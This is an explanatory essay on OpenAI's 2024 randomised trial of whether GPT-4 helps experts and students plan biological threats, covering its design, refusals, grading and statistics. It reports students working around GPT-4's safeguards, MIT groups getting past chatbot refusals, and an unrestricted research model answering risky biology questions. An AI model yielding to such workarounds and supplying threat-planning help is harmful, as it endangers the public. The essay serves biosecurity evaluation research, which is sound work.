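# OpenAI's 2024 study of whether GPT-4 helps people plan biological threats

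## What the study was meant to find out

On 31 January 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a randomised study of whether its language model GPT-4 helps people work out how to create a biological threat. Tejal Patwardhan is the first author of the write-up, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The co-authors include Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity firm whose specialists wrote the tasks and graded the answers. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and experience in a wet lab (a laboratory where people handle biological materials) and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. People with GPT-4 scored slightly higher, and OpenAI concluded that the model gives "at most a mild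 uplift" in the accuracy of answers. OpenAI also reported that the differences were not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce gaps of that size too often to meet the usual standard. This last finding is disputed, and it depends on a correction for running many tests at once. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that a single test of total accuracy, without the correction, would have been significant.

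### The missing comparison

By 2023, researchers and policymakers worried that chatbots could help someone plan a biological attack. Several teams, including OpenAI's, had shown that people could get dangerous biological information out of GPT-4 and similar models, mostly through red-teaming, in which testers try to elicit harmful output from a system. Nobody had established whether that output gave people more help than a search engine would. Sandbrink, in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), called this "an open question" and gave reasons to expect that models would eventually become more useful than search engines: they combine many sources, they can explain things at a non-expert's level, and they can bring up a variable that the user did not know to ask about.

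*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise at MIT. Students and instructors without scientific training split into three groups of three or four and spent one hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots to walk them through planning a deliberate pandemic. The chatbots answered most questions freely, and the groups that met refusals found ways around them. Soice and colleagues concluded that once somebody credibly identifies a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, language models will put it within reach of many people, including some who have hardly any training in laboratory work.

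They openly described the method as a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records. A bigger problem is that no group did the same work without a chatbot. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the missing baseline. The students could also use search engines on their own devices and had already heard experts discuss biorisk, so the chatbots were not the only possible source of what they achieved. With only a search engine, they might have got just as far in an hour, or not nearly as far. The exercise is therefore decent evidence of what chatbots would output in 2023, but it provides almost no evidence of how much the chatbots changed what those students could do.

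Informed people disagreed about the answer. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, had said that some steps in making bioweapons need knowledge that search engines and textbooks don't supply, and that AI tools could fill in some of it (Anders, 2024, *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*). But in the same month as the study, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models provided nothing new beyond what was already online, as quoted by Peppin and colleagues. OpenAI knew of only one earlier exercise that had compared a model with existing resources, by Mouton and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute.

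### OpenAI's own reasons for asking

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was six weeks old when the study appeared. Under this policy, the company would score its models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below.

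A policy like that needs measurements, and few existed. Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness and the study's last author, said "We really need to have science" in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

For biology, OpenAI rated a model low if its information was about as useful as textbooks and search engines. A model reached medium if it meaningfully helped experts create a known threat. It reached high if it gave that help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, or if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat. The study's two cohorts match these levels closely, since a real improvement among the biologists would bear on the medium level and one among the students on the high level. The policy document also sketched the test in an illustrative scorecard with placeholders for results. The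 scorecard listed a "GPT vs search" evaluation of people with doctorates and of undergraduates, with accuracy, completeness and innovation as the measures.

Some reporters thought the timing was political. Gizmodo, in a passage that Anders quotes, suggested that OpenAI was under pressure from policymakers and wanted to ease their concerns. OpenAI stood to gain from a reassuring result, which is a fair reason to examine its analysis closely. But it had published an outline of the test the previous December, and it hoped to reuse the test as a "tripwire", an early warning about later, stronger models.

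### Uplift, and how to tell it from luck

Uplift is how much better a person performs with an AI model than a similar person does without it. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running trials that measure it. They call the term a misnomer because some trials find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends "treatment effect" instead, which covers a gain, a loss or no change. It also says OpenAI uses "uplift" for differences between versions of a model, but in the January 2024 study OpenAI used it for differences between people's scores.

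To measure GPT-4's effect, OpenAI compared a model group, which had GPT-4, with an internet-only control group of similar people who did the same tasks without it. The study needed two groups because the same person can't attempt a task for the first time both with and without GPT-4. OpenAI assigned participants to the groups at random. If participants had chosen for themselves, the keenest chatbot users or the weakest biologists might have favored GPT-4, making it hard to separate its effect from their own abilities. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody thought to measure.

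That only holds on average. Each of OpenAI's groups had 25 people, so a few unusually good biologists in one group can shift its mean. The problem is worse in smaller trials. In a 20-person trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one participant accounted for about 85% of a group's combined score.

A p-value measures how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, trace one way of calculating it, which uses the random assignment of participants, to the statistician Ronald Fisher. A researcher assumes that GPT-4 changed none of the scores, shuffles the labels "model" and "internet-only" among the participants ten thousand times, and counts how often the shuffled model group leads by at least as much as the real one did.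 If that happens 300 times, the p-value is 0.03. OpenAI used standard tests based on the same logic. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, add the often forgotten condition that a p-value can be read this way only if every other assumption also holds, including the assumption that nobody chose which results to present after seeing them.

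By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value falls below a limit fixed in advance, usually 0.05. When there is no true effect, this limit is the long-run rate of false positives, in which researchers report an effect that does not exist. A stricter limit reduces false positives, but with the same number of participants it also increases false negatives, in which researchers miss a real effect. For OpenAI, a false positive would mean treating a harmless model as dangerous and taking some unnecessary precautions, while a false negative would mean overlooking a model that helps people plan an attack.

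"Not statistically significant" does not mean "no effect". As Greenland and colleagues explain, a p-value above 0.05 shows only that the data would not be unusual if there were no effect. The same data might fit a moderate effect just as well or better. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found that people in every group persistently made this kind of mistake.

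Within months of OpenAI's study, the survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cited it, together with the RAND exercise, as suggesting that language models are not more helpful than internet search. Further on, the survey described the studies in this area as small and inconclusive, which is the description that the statistics support.

### Known threats, on paper

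OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation (forming a plan), acquisition (obtaining what the plan needs), magnification (producing more of the agent), formulation (preparing it for use) and release (spreading it). Gryphon's specialists wrote one task for each stage, and every participant attempted all five. This let OpenAI see whether GPT-4 helped more at some stages than at others.

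Participants answered in writing and didn't make anything, so their scores don't measure whether they could carry out a plan. Someone with complete, correct instructions can still fail in the laboratory for lack of equipment, materials or practical skill. OpenAI stated that information alone is not enough to create a threat and that the study did not test physical construction. Peppin and colleagues describe access to information as an early step in a long process, and as of late 2024 they knew of no empirical study connecting the information people get from language models to success at the later steps. Researchers have since started to study hands-on work directly, as in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025).

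Readers can easily mistake findings about planning for findings about attacks. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that the RAND team had drawn a conclusion about the risk of attacks from an exercise about making plans. He also thought that OpenAI's phrase about a mild uplift in "threat creation" might overstate its results. His objection to the wording, at least, is reasonable, because OpenAI measured the quality of written answers.

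OpenAI also limited the study to whether a model could widen access to threats that experts already understand, and did not examine whether it could help someone devise a new one. It reasoned that access was the more immediate risk because current models are strongest at pulling together existing written information, and that models would probably speed up the search for information on known threats before they could help invent new ones. Studying access first is sensible, but the reasoning includes a forecast that the study did not test. Even a clear null result would not have covered the part of the framework's "high" level about experts and novel threats.

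### Three design principles

Having settled on access to information, OpenAI set itself three rules.

The first was to test with people. The cheaper alternative is an automated benchmark, in which a program asks the model fixed questions and checks the replies against stored answers. OpenAI argued that people get more out of a model than a fixed script does, because they reword questions that fail, spot errors and follow up. A benchmark also provides no data on human performance to compare. Red-teaming does involve people, but as Paskov and colleagues note, it often lacks the controlled structure needed to estimate cause and effect reliably.

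The second rule was to draw out everything the model could do. Unskilled users would make it look weaker than it is, and a determined attacker might learn to use it well. Participants were therefore taught how to prompt language models and what mistakes to expect, and had time to practise and ask facilitators questions. Experts in the model group used research-only GPT-4, which answered risky biology questions without refusing. Students in the model group used the standard version, which could refuse, and some spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. So OpenAI followed the rule much more fully for experts than for students. For security reasons, it also switched off web browsing and data analysis for both cohorts, so neither had GPT-4's full capabilities.

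The third rule was to measure risk as an improvement over existing resources, which the MIT exercise had not done. The internet-only group could use search engines, online databases, articles and whatever its members already knew, but no generative AI. The model group could use all of these plus GPT-4, so the difference between the groups' scores estimates how much GPT-4 helped.

What counts as "existing resources" keeps changing, though. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of this kind, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that AI-written text is spreading across the web, so people in a control group may get help from AI without opening a chatbot. Some developers have changed the comparison. The trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* compared the new model with Kimi K3, another AI model, on the view that a release decision should depend on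 how much the new model adds to the AI people can already use.

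## Choosing the participants and the comparison

OpenAI recruited two cohorts of 50 people and randomly split each one in half, which gave it four groups of 25.

| Cohort | Internet-only group | Model group |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 25 people with the internet | 25 people with the internet and research-only GPT-4 |
| Students | 25 people with the internet | 25 people with the internet and standard GPT-4 |

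Each row of the table is a separate randomised comparison. The experts with GPT-4 should resemble the experts without it, apart from chance differences, and the same goes for the students. But expertise was not randomly assigned, so comparing the rows also reflects everything else that differed between the cohorts.

Having two cohorts let OpenAI study GPT-4's effect separately at each level of expertise, but it made the estimates less precise. Each group had 25 people instead of the 50 that a single cohort of 100 would have allowed, so the study could reliably detect only very large effects.

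### Who took part

The experts all had doctorates. Students needed only one university biology course to take part, but many had studied much more biology than that. Their median age was 25, and OpenAI found them more educated and experienced than it had expected. It therefore declined to use their results to draw strong conclusions about students in general, or about how students compare with experts.

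It's hard to say which way this skewed the result. An experienced student can find more with a search engine, which leaves less for GPT-4 to add. But that student is also better at spotting wrong answers and asking useful follow-up questions. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting from AI, while experts in neighboring fields may use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They found no clear sign that earlier biology experience changed how much language models helped, though they could check this for only one task.

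Hong and colleagues also avoided a problem with OpenAI's recruitment. A study of beginners needs an upper limit on participants' experience, but OpenAI set only a minimum for its students. Hong and colleagues admitted nobody with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques.

### Two versions of GPT-4

The experts and students used different models, which is the biggest flaw in the comparison between the two cohorts. The students had a standard version of GPT-4, equivalent to the gpt-4-0613 model available to developers, and it could refuse questions that the experts' research-only version answered. OpenAI did this mainly for security, giving the unrestricted model only to vetted experts working at a monitored site. It also thought this would make up for the experts' lack of practice with chatbots, since they wouldn't need jailbreaks (prompts designed to get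 around a model's safeguards).

OpenAI counted refusals in two ways. A loose keyword search flagged 30 student conversations, about 10%, and 3 expert conversations, about 1%. GPT-4, used as a classifier, flagged 28 responses in the student group and 17 in the expert group. Both counts include a few technical errors, such as lost connections, that looked like refusals in the logs.

The gap between students and experts is ten to one by keyword and less than two to one by classifier, so it's unclear how much more often the students ran into trouble. The two measures may also count different units. OpenAI uses "response" elsewhere in its appendix for one participant's answer to one task. If it means the same here, each model group had at most 125 responses (25 people times five tasks), and the classifier found a problem behind roughly 22% of the student answers and 14% of the expert answers.

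Counting refusals also misses some of the ways safeguards hinder participants. A student who gets around the safeguards by rewording a question loses time but leaves no refusal to count. Researchers interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* mentioned another problem, that a model with safeguards can give a harmless but unhelpful reply.

The experts gained more from GPT-4 than the students did. This may be because people who already know biology can get more out of a model, or because the experts' version was less likely to withhold information. OpenAI can't separate these explanations, because only students used standard GPT-4 and only experts used the research-only version.

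The two versions may also have differed in more than their refusals. OpenAI read a small sample of conversations and found that research-only GPT-4 wrote longer lists (18 items instead of 10 in one example), included more statistics and was more likely to cite sources, some of them invented. Longer lists could raise a completeness score whoever was asking. But the experts asked more detailed questions, which may explain some of the extra detail.

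Even if both cohorts had used the same model, the comparison between them would have been weak. Each cohort's gain is the difference between two averages, so the difference between the gains includes chance errors from four averages. If scores are equally spread out in every group, the typical chance error in that difference is about 1.4 (√2) times the error in one cohort's gain.

So the two cohorts are best read separately. The expert result concerns what knowledgeable people might achieve with GPT-4 if it had no safeguards, and OpenAI warned that users of the public model might not see the same gain. The student result concerns a model with its safeguards on, and probably understates how much an unrestricted GPT-4 would have helped them, though by how much is uncertain. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report that 89.6% of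 their participants had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite safeguards, but that figure is self-reported and concerns later models.

The company fixed the mismatch in its next study of this kind. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, the newer model GPT-4o, or a research-only version of GPT-4o. This design can show how much refusals matter in each group and whether experts still gain more than novices when both use the same model.

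### Access to GPT-4 was optional

OpenAI let people in the model groups decide whether and when to use GPT-4, and recorded the web pages they opened and the messages they sent. Both cohorts opened fewer pages per question when they had GPT-4, and students seemed to send it more messages than experts did. A small share of participants either never used GPT-4 or relied on it entirely.

Participants replaced some of their searching with GPT-4 instead of using GPT-4 in addition to their usual searching. Hong and colleagues saw the same shift in their trial. The measured effect is what GPT-4 contributed minus what the skipped searches would have found, so someone who trusts a wrong reply could do worse with the model than without it.

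OpenAI compared everyone who had access to GPT-4 with everyone who didn't, without adjusting for how much people used it. Statisticians call this intention-to-treat analysis. It estimates the effect of having access, which is smaller than the effect of using the model if some people ignore it. For example, if a fifth of a group never opens GPT-4 and the model raises everyone else's score by one point, the group's average gain is 0.8 points. OpenAI describes the non-users as a small fraction, so they probably reduced the measured effect only modestly.

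Dropping the participants who didn't use GPT-4 would have been worse. A biologist may ignore GPT-4 because they already know the answer. If OpenAI removed such people from the model group, similar people would remain in the internet-only group, because nobody can tell which of its members would have ignored GPT-4. The model group would then look weaker for a reason unrelated to GPT-4.

Whether a result is statistically significant can depend on which participants are counted. In one laboratory task in the trial by Hong and colleagues, 68.8% of all the people assigned to language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the p-value was 0.025. The researchers based their main results on everyone they had assigned. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized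 Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends describing such findings as the effect of "assignment to" AI access, to make clear that some people may not have used it.

OpenAI defended optional use as realistic, since an attacker might also underestimate a chatbot. This is a fair point about typical behavior, but it conflicts with OpenAI's aim of drawing out everything GPT-4 could do. An early warning should also cover attackers who use the model well. Ordinary users can fall far short of that. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. Using a model more may not close the gap. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users did no better at the task they examined, but this is weak evidence because people chose how much to use the models.

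### Training and experience with chatbots

All participants took a course on using language models, including those who would not have access to GPT-4 in the study. OpenAI wrote the material and Gryphon Scientific taught it. Participants learned to prompt a model for step-by-step reasoning, evidence and any uncertainty in its answers. The course also covered common jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

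Training both groups keeps the comparison fair. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that a course given only to the model group might accidentally teach its members some biology and inflate their lead over the other group.

But a short course can't replace months of practice. About half of the students used language models every day outside the study, while very few of the experts did. OpenAI found that this experience had no effect on accuracy, but it had too few people at each level to be confident. If practice does help, it would have favored the students, whereas the difference in refusals favored the experts. This is another reason not to attribute the gap between the cohorts to expertise.

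Within a cohort, random assignment should spread experienced users evenly across the two groups, but with only 25 people in each, the split could easily be uneven. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested sorting participants by experience first and then randomising within each level, which takes little effort and makes an uneven split less likely.

### Individuals, five hours and no extra tools

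Participants worked alone. OpenAI argued that individuals have carried out biological attacks and can be hard to identify, though it acknowledged that groups have carried out attacks too. Working alone also has a statistical advantage, because a team produces only one set of answers. In teams of three, the size that RAND used, 100 people would have given OpenAI about eight teams per group instead of 25 individuals. However, the study can't show whether GPT-4 helps a team whose members already fill gaps in one another's knowledge.

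For security reasons, each person had a single supervised session of up to five hours. The limit doesn't seem to have been very tight, since only two of the 100 participants ran out of time. The median expert finished in 3.03 hours and the median student in 3.16. More time might still have helped, because a participant can stop at an answer that seems good enough, while a determined attacker could spend weeks checking and improving it.

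Later researchers allowed far more time. Zhang and colleagues gave participants up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks, and Hong and colleagues ran 39 sessions of four hours each. But models can change during a longer study. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and both longer trials gave participants new models partway through. OpenAI's short sessions made it easier to know exactly what it had tested.

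OpenAI had switched off GPT-4's web browsing and data analysis, and conceded that these tools could have made it noticeably more useful. The lack of browsing may have mattered less than it seems, because participants could search the web themselves and paste what they found into the chat. They had no equally easy substitute for data analysis.

### Screening and supervision

All participants were US citizens or permanent residents. Each passed a criminal background check, signed a confidentiality agreement and gave informed consent under the supervision of Gryphon's ethics board. They also took courses on handling sensitive information and on dual-use research, which could be used for both good and harm. OpenAI and Gryphon based each task on a different biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan for one weapon.

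The experts faced stricter rules because some of them had the research-only model. They worked at a secure site, where staff took away their phones. OpenAI ran the models on isolated servers, encrypted the connections and allowed access only during the experiment.

Screening was necessary, but it made the participants less like the people the study was meant to represent. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can't recruit real attackers, and that the students and professionals who stand in for them have different motives and constraints. Pay can make up for some of these differences. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends paying an hourly rate plus bonuses for good performance, to approximate the persistence of a motivated attacker, but warns that bonuses also give people a reason to cheat.

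Cheating matters most in the internet-only groups. OpenAI told their members that any use of generative AI, including AI features in search engines, would disqualify them. A proctor in the room watched the experts' screens, but OpenAI does not describe the same in-person checks for students, who were much more likely to use chatbots out of habit. There is no evidence that students broke the rule. If some did, they would have raised the internet-only scores and made GPT-4 look less useful.

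Blocking AI tools is safer than relying on a rule, but it doesn't always work. Hong and colleagues blocked them on participants' devices and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group still reported occasionally using AI for the study. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

### Why OpenAI stopped at 100 people

OpenAI tried to keep the sample as small as it could without ruining the study, because of cost, time and what it called information hazards, the harm that can come from spreading dangerous knowledge. It wanted to repeat the test on later models, and each repeat would expose new people to sensitive material, as would similar tests by other developers.

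This concern is reasonable, but OpenAI also learned from the study that people could already find detailed instructions and troubleshooting advice with a quick internet search. If that is true, showing similar material to another hundred people who had passed background checks would have added little danger. A study that is too small can also expose more people to such material in the long run, because researchers may have to repeat it to get a clear answer.

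Walsh reports that OpenAI paid experts $100 an hour. At that rate, five hours for all 50 experts would cost $25,000, which is not much for a company of OpenAI's size. Security, software, recruitment and expert grading together probably cost more, and some of those costs also grow with each additional participant.

OpenAI also said that 25 people per group had been enough to include some who relied heavily on GPT-4, though this did not ensure that the study could measure GPT-4's effect precisely. OpenAI planned to use the study's data to calculate how many participants later rounds would need.

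## Setting the tasks and grading the answers

More participants would have made the scores more precise, but that only helps if the scores measure the right thing. Whether they do depends on what OpenAI asked people to do and how it graded their answers.

### One task per stage

Gryphon's five tasks, one per stage, were all narrow and specific. OpenAI published only the acquisition task, which required participants to write a step-by-step procedure. Participants did the tasks in random order, so that practice at searching or prompting would not always benefit the same stage.

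RAND had used a much more open exercise. Walsh describes 15 teams of three people, each planning how to reach one of four harmful outcomes by any route they chose. That is closer to what an attacker would do, but graders then have to compare very different documents. Graders can check narrow tasks point by point against known correct answers, but participants already know what to look for. Someone planning alone has to work out which questions to ask, and a chatbot might be especially useful for that. Sandbrink had given this as one reason to expect chatbots to overtake search engines, but most of OpenAI's tasks probably gave GPT-4 little chance to help in this way.

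Using a different biological agent and process for each task was a sensible security precaution, but it makes the results for individual stages hard to interpret. If GPT-4 helped more with magnification than with release, the cause could be the stage, the agent, or how hard Gryphon's question was. Several tasks per stage would have helped to separate these explanations. Because the agents and processes differed, the five scores also can't be combined into an estimate of how often one person would get a whole plan right.

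OpenAI's experiment used five tasks about five agents, although Walsh wrote that it "used just one threat scenario". His concern that the results might not apply to other scenarios still has some merit, because one question covers only a small part of what a stage involves. OpenAI said it could not be sure that the questions captured every aspect of each type of task. Walsh was also right that specific tasks make grading manageable, since 100 people doing five tasks each produce up to 500 answers.

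Researchers interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggested testing tasks on a few people and revising them before running the full study. OpenAI doesn't mention a pilot. Many of the same researchers were highly doubtful that planning on paper is a good stand-in for a realistic route to a weapon, however well the tasks are written.

### The five measures

OpenAI recorded five things about each answer:

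- Accuracy, from 1 to 10: whether the answer included all the key steps. A 10 meant that the participant had successfully completed the task.
- Completeness, from 1 to 10: whether it included the "tacit information" needed to carry out those steps. A 10 meant that no necessary detail was missing.
- Innovation, from 1 to 10: whether the participant came up with a new approach, including one that Gryphon had not anticipated.
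- Time taken, which OpenAI extracted from the participant data.
- Self-rated difficulty, from 1 to 10, with 10 the hardest.

Accuracy comes closest to measuring what OpenAI wanted to know. Completeness is less clear as a measure, because tacit knowledge usually means skill that people struggle to put into words, and a written answer can capture only the part that someone managed to write down.

Innovation is a poor measure for these tasks because participants have no reason to invent a technique when a well-known one solves the problem. OpenAI suggested this as a possible explanation for the low innovation scores in every group. Self-rated difficulty can also be misleading, since someone who accepts a confident but wrong reply from GPT-4 may find the task easy and still do badly.

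### Who graded the answers

Gryphon wrote a rubric for each task, based on what an ideal answer would contain, with detailed criteria for accuracy, completeness and innovation. A Gryphon biorisk expert with a doctorate in virology and more than ten years' experience scored the answers. A second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI then checked them using a language model as an automated grader. The human graders did not see which group an answer came from.

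Having one person score everything helps because a harsh grader is harsh to both groups, and the effect cancels out when OpenAI subtracts one average from the other. Inconsistency doesn't cancel out in the same way. A grader who gives a 5 in the morning and a 7 in the afternoon to answers of the same quality adds random variation to both groups' scores, which makes a real difference harder to detect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists such unreliable measures among the threats to a study's statistical conclusions.

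Researchers usually measure inconsistency in grading by having two people grade the same answers independently and reporting how often they agree. OpenAI's second expert "confirmed" the scores, which suggests the expert saw them first. People who see an existing score tend to stay near it, so confirmation is weaker evidence than an independent grade. OpenAI doesn't report how often the second expert or the automated grader disagreed, or what happened when they did.

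The graders, whom OpenAI calls external, worked for a separate company, Gryphon. Gryphon also wrote the tasks and the rubrics, and Casagrande is one of the study's authors. Graders with no role in the study would have been more likely to notice a badly written criterion.

### The missed-step rule

A participant who missed a preliminary step got no accuracy points for more advanced steps in that part of the task, even if those steps were correct. OpenAI reasoned that failing at a basic step would prevent success at the later ones.

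Suppose the task is to explain how to bake a loaf of bread, and the rubric gives one point for each of ten steps. Anna forgets the yeast, which is step 2, but gets everything else right. Ben gets the first six steps right and leaves out the rest, including baking the loaf.

| Answer | Correct steps | Score with one point per step | Score with the missed-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 and 3 to 10 | 9 | 1 |
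| Ben | 1 to 6 | 6 | 6 |

The rule reverses their order. Anna knows more about baking than Ben has written down, but she has described how to make a brick. (Ben's dough never gets baked either, though he still keeps his six points.)

The rule can also exaggerate help with early steps and hide help with later ones. If a chatbot reminds Anna about the yeast, her score jumps from 1 to 10, whereas a simple count would give her one extra point. But if she had forgotten the yeast and also got the oven temperature wrong, a chatbot that corrected only the temperature would not raise her score.

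The missed-step rule tends to spread out the scores across a group. If everyone has the same chance, *p*, of getting each of the ten steps right, and the steps are independent, a simple count of correct steps averages 10*p*. Under the missed-step rule, the average is *p* + *p*² + … + *p*¹⁰, because a participant earns the third point, for example, only by getting the first three steps right.

With *p* at 80%, the simple count averages 8 points with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.3. The missed-step rule gives an average of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 3.3. If a chatbot raises *p* to 85%, the simple count rises by 0.5 points and the missed-step score by about 1.0, but the missed-step scores are also spread almost three times as widely. Relative to the spread, the gain is about a third smaller under the missed-step rule, so a study would need roughly twice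 as many participants to detect it equally well.

Real scores won't follow this model exactly, because people differ in ability. OpenAI's wording also suggests that a missed step cancelled credit only within one section of a rubric, which would weaken the effect. Still, this kind of scoring probably made a small study less sensitive, unless GPT-4 was particularly good at supplying the early steps.

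Walsh objected that someone who made one early error and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who found nothing. He wanted researchers to look at which steps people missed, and why. Anna's 1 is fair if the question is whether her written plan would work as it stands. But OpenAI set out to measure access to information, and Anna found nearly all of it. A real baker would also see that the dough hadn't risen and look up the reason, whereas OpenAI's participants got no such feedback.

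The graders had to judge each step to apply the rule, so OpenAI could have reported a simple count next to the official score with little extra work. A large gap between the two would have shown that early omissions were driving the results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that studies this small should combine their numbers with observations of how people worked. OpenAI read ten responses from each cohort's model group, but it mostly reports how people and models wrote, and doesn't say which steps participants missed.

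### Completeness or length?

People with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers with more relevant details, and their completeness scores were slightly higher. OpenAI was unsure how to interpret this, because language models produce long text by default, while someone searching the web may find a detail, recognise that it's important and still not write it down. The difference in scores could therefore reflect what people recorded more than what they knew.

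*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes the general problem as AI raising scores through "superficial fluency or verbosity". That probably doesn't fully describe the problem in this study, because Gryphon's graders looked for particular details, so padding alone should not have earned points. But a participant who pastes in a long reply from GPT-4 will include some of those details by luck, even ones whose importance they don't understand.

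A detail missing from a written answer matters to someone who has to follow another person's instructions. It matters less to an attacker working alone, who can use the detail without writing it down or look it up again. OpenAI studied individuals working alone, so the completeness scores probably overstate how much GPT-4 added to what they could find.

The same problem can affect accuracy. An experienced biologist might leave out an early step because it seems too obvious to mention, and would then lose credit for the later steps as well under the missed-step rule. GPT-4 rarely leaves out obvious steps, so some of the gain in accuracy could come from GPT-4 spelling out things that the experts already knew.

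Adjusting the scores for length would not solve this, because GPT-4 made some answers longer by supplying useful information, and the adjustment would remove that benefit too. It would be better to give everyone a form with the same headings, or to interview participants afterwards about the details they left out. If internet-only participants could supply most of the missing details when asked, the difference in completeness would mainly reflect how much each group wrote down.

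### Could the graders recognise GPT-4's writing?

Hiding the group labels protects against bias only if graders can't guess them. GPT-4's writing is often recognisable, for example by the long lists the research-only version produced. A grader working through hundreds of answers could have learned to spot pasted text, although some participants with GPT-4 hardly used it or put its replies into their own words.

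This could push the scores up or down. A grader impressed by polished text might be generous, while one who knew about hallucinations might check it more strictly. The rubric limits both tendencies because a step is usually either present or missing, but it leaves more room for judgment about whether the detail is "sufficient".

There is no evidence that the graders guessed which group an answer came from, but OpenAI doesn't report checking. It could easily have asked graders to write down which group they thought each answer came from after scoring it. If they were right about half the time, they couldn't tell the groups apart, but if they were right 80% of the time, readers should be more careful with the scores that depend most on judgment.

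The automated grader raises a similar concern. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites research in which automated graders recognized text from their own model family and scored it more favorably. OpenAI doesn't identify its grading model, but if it was a version of GPT-4, it was checking the scores of answers that GPT-4 had partly written. Any effect on the final results was probably small because two people had already scored the answers.

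### Do the tasks separate experts from students?

One way to check a new test is to give it to people who ought to score differently. Biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience should do better than students on biology questions. If they don't, the test may be measuring something other than knowledge of biology.

Soon after publication, one reader suspected that experts with only the internet had not done notably better than students with only the internet. OpenAI's summary gives a rough idea of the gap. On the magnification and formulation tasks, it says, GPT-4 brought students up to the experts' baseline, so the experts must have started ahead there. But GPT-4 raised students' accuracy by an average of only 0.25 points per task, or 1.25 points over all five. Unless it lowered their scores on the other three tasks, the experts' lead on these two can't have averaged much more than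 0.6 points out of 10. (This limit is loose, because OpenAI says that scores rose on "almost all" tasks, not on every one.)

A lead that small has several possible explanations, and they have very different implications:

- The tasks or the grading may be too noisy to detect differences in skill. In that case, a small difference between people with and without GPT-4 says little about GPT-4, because the study might have missed a large benefit too.
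- The cohorts may have been too similar. Many of the students had studied a lot of biology, and a doctorate in one area of biology doesn't make someone an expert on these five agents. The tasks could then be perfectly good, and the study would simply lack real beginners and real specialists.
- Searching may matter more than knowing biology. The ease of finding detailed instructions online fits this explanation. If anyone who searches well can answer the questions, a chatbot that supplies expert knowledge has little to add on paper, and the harder obstacles are probably in the laboratory.
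- The experts' lead on magnification and formulation may have been real, and GPT-4 may have closed it. This is the most worrying possibility, because it would mean that a chatbot had made up for missing expertise on two of the five stages.

The evidence for the last explanation is weak. OpenAI picked out the two tasks after seeing the results for all five, and with 25 people in each group, two averages can easily match by chance. OpenAI's caution about comparing its students with its experts also applies here.

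The small gap between experts and students is probably due in large part to the similarity of the cohorts and the ease of searching, but the test may also have been weak. GPT-4 raised the experts' own accuracy by 0.88 points on average, which may be more than their doctorates and laboratory experience added on the two tasks where they led. Either GPT-4 was remarkably useful or the tasks were not very sensitive to expertise, and we can't tell which from the averages alone.

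A small pilot before the main study could have shown whether the tasks worked as a test of knowledge. Gryphon could have given them to a few specialists in the relevant agents and a few people with no background in biology, all using only the internet. If the specialists hadn't done much better, Gryphon would have known to rewrite the tasks before giving them to the study's 100 participants.

### What outsiders can't check

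OpenAI released raw data with the study but withheld four of the five tasks and the full rubrics, saying that publishing them could spread dangerous knowledge. Outsiders can therefore examine the statistics, but they can't check whether the questions were sensible, the model answers were correct or the graders applied the rubrics consistently.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, which appeared more than a year after OpenAI's study, lists what developers should report about their chemical and biological tests. Its first version covers automated benchmarks and says that trials with human participants need further guidance, so formally grading OpenAI's study against it would be unfair. But many of its criteria concern grading by people, and those apply easily to the study.

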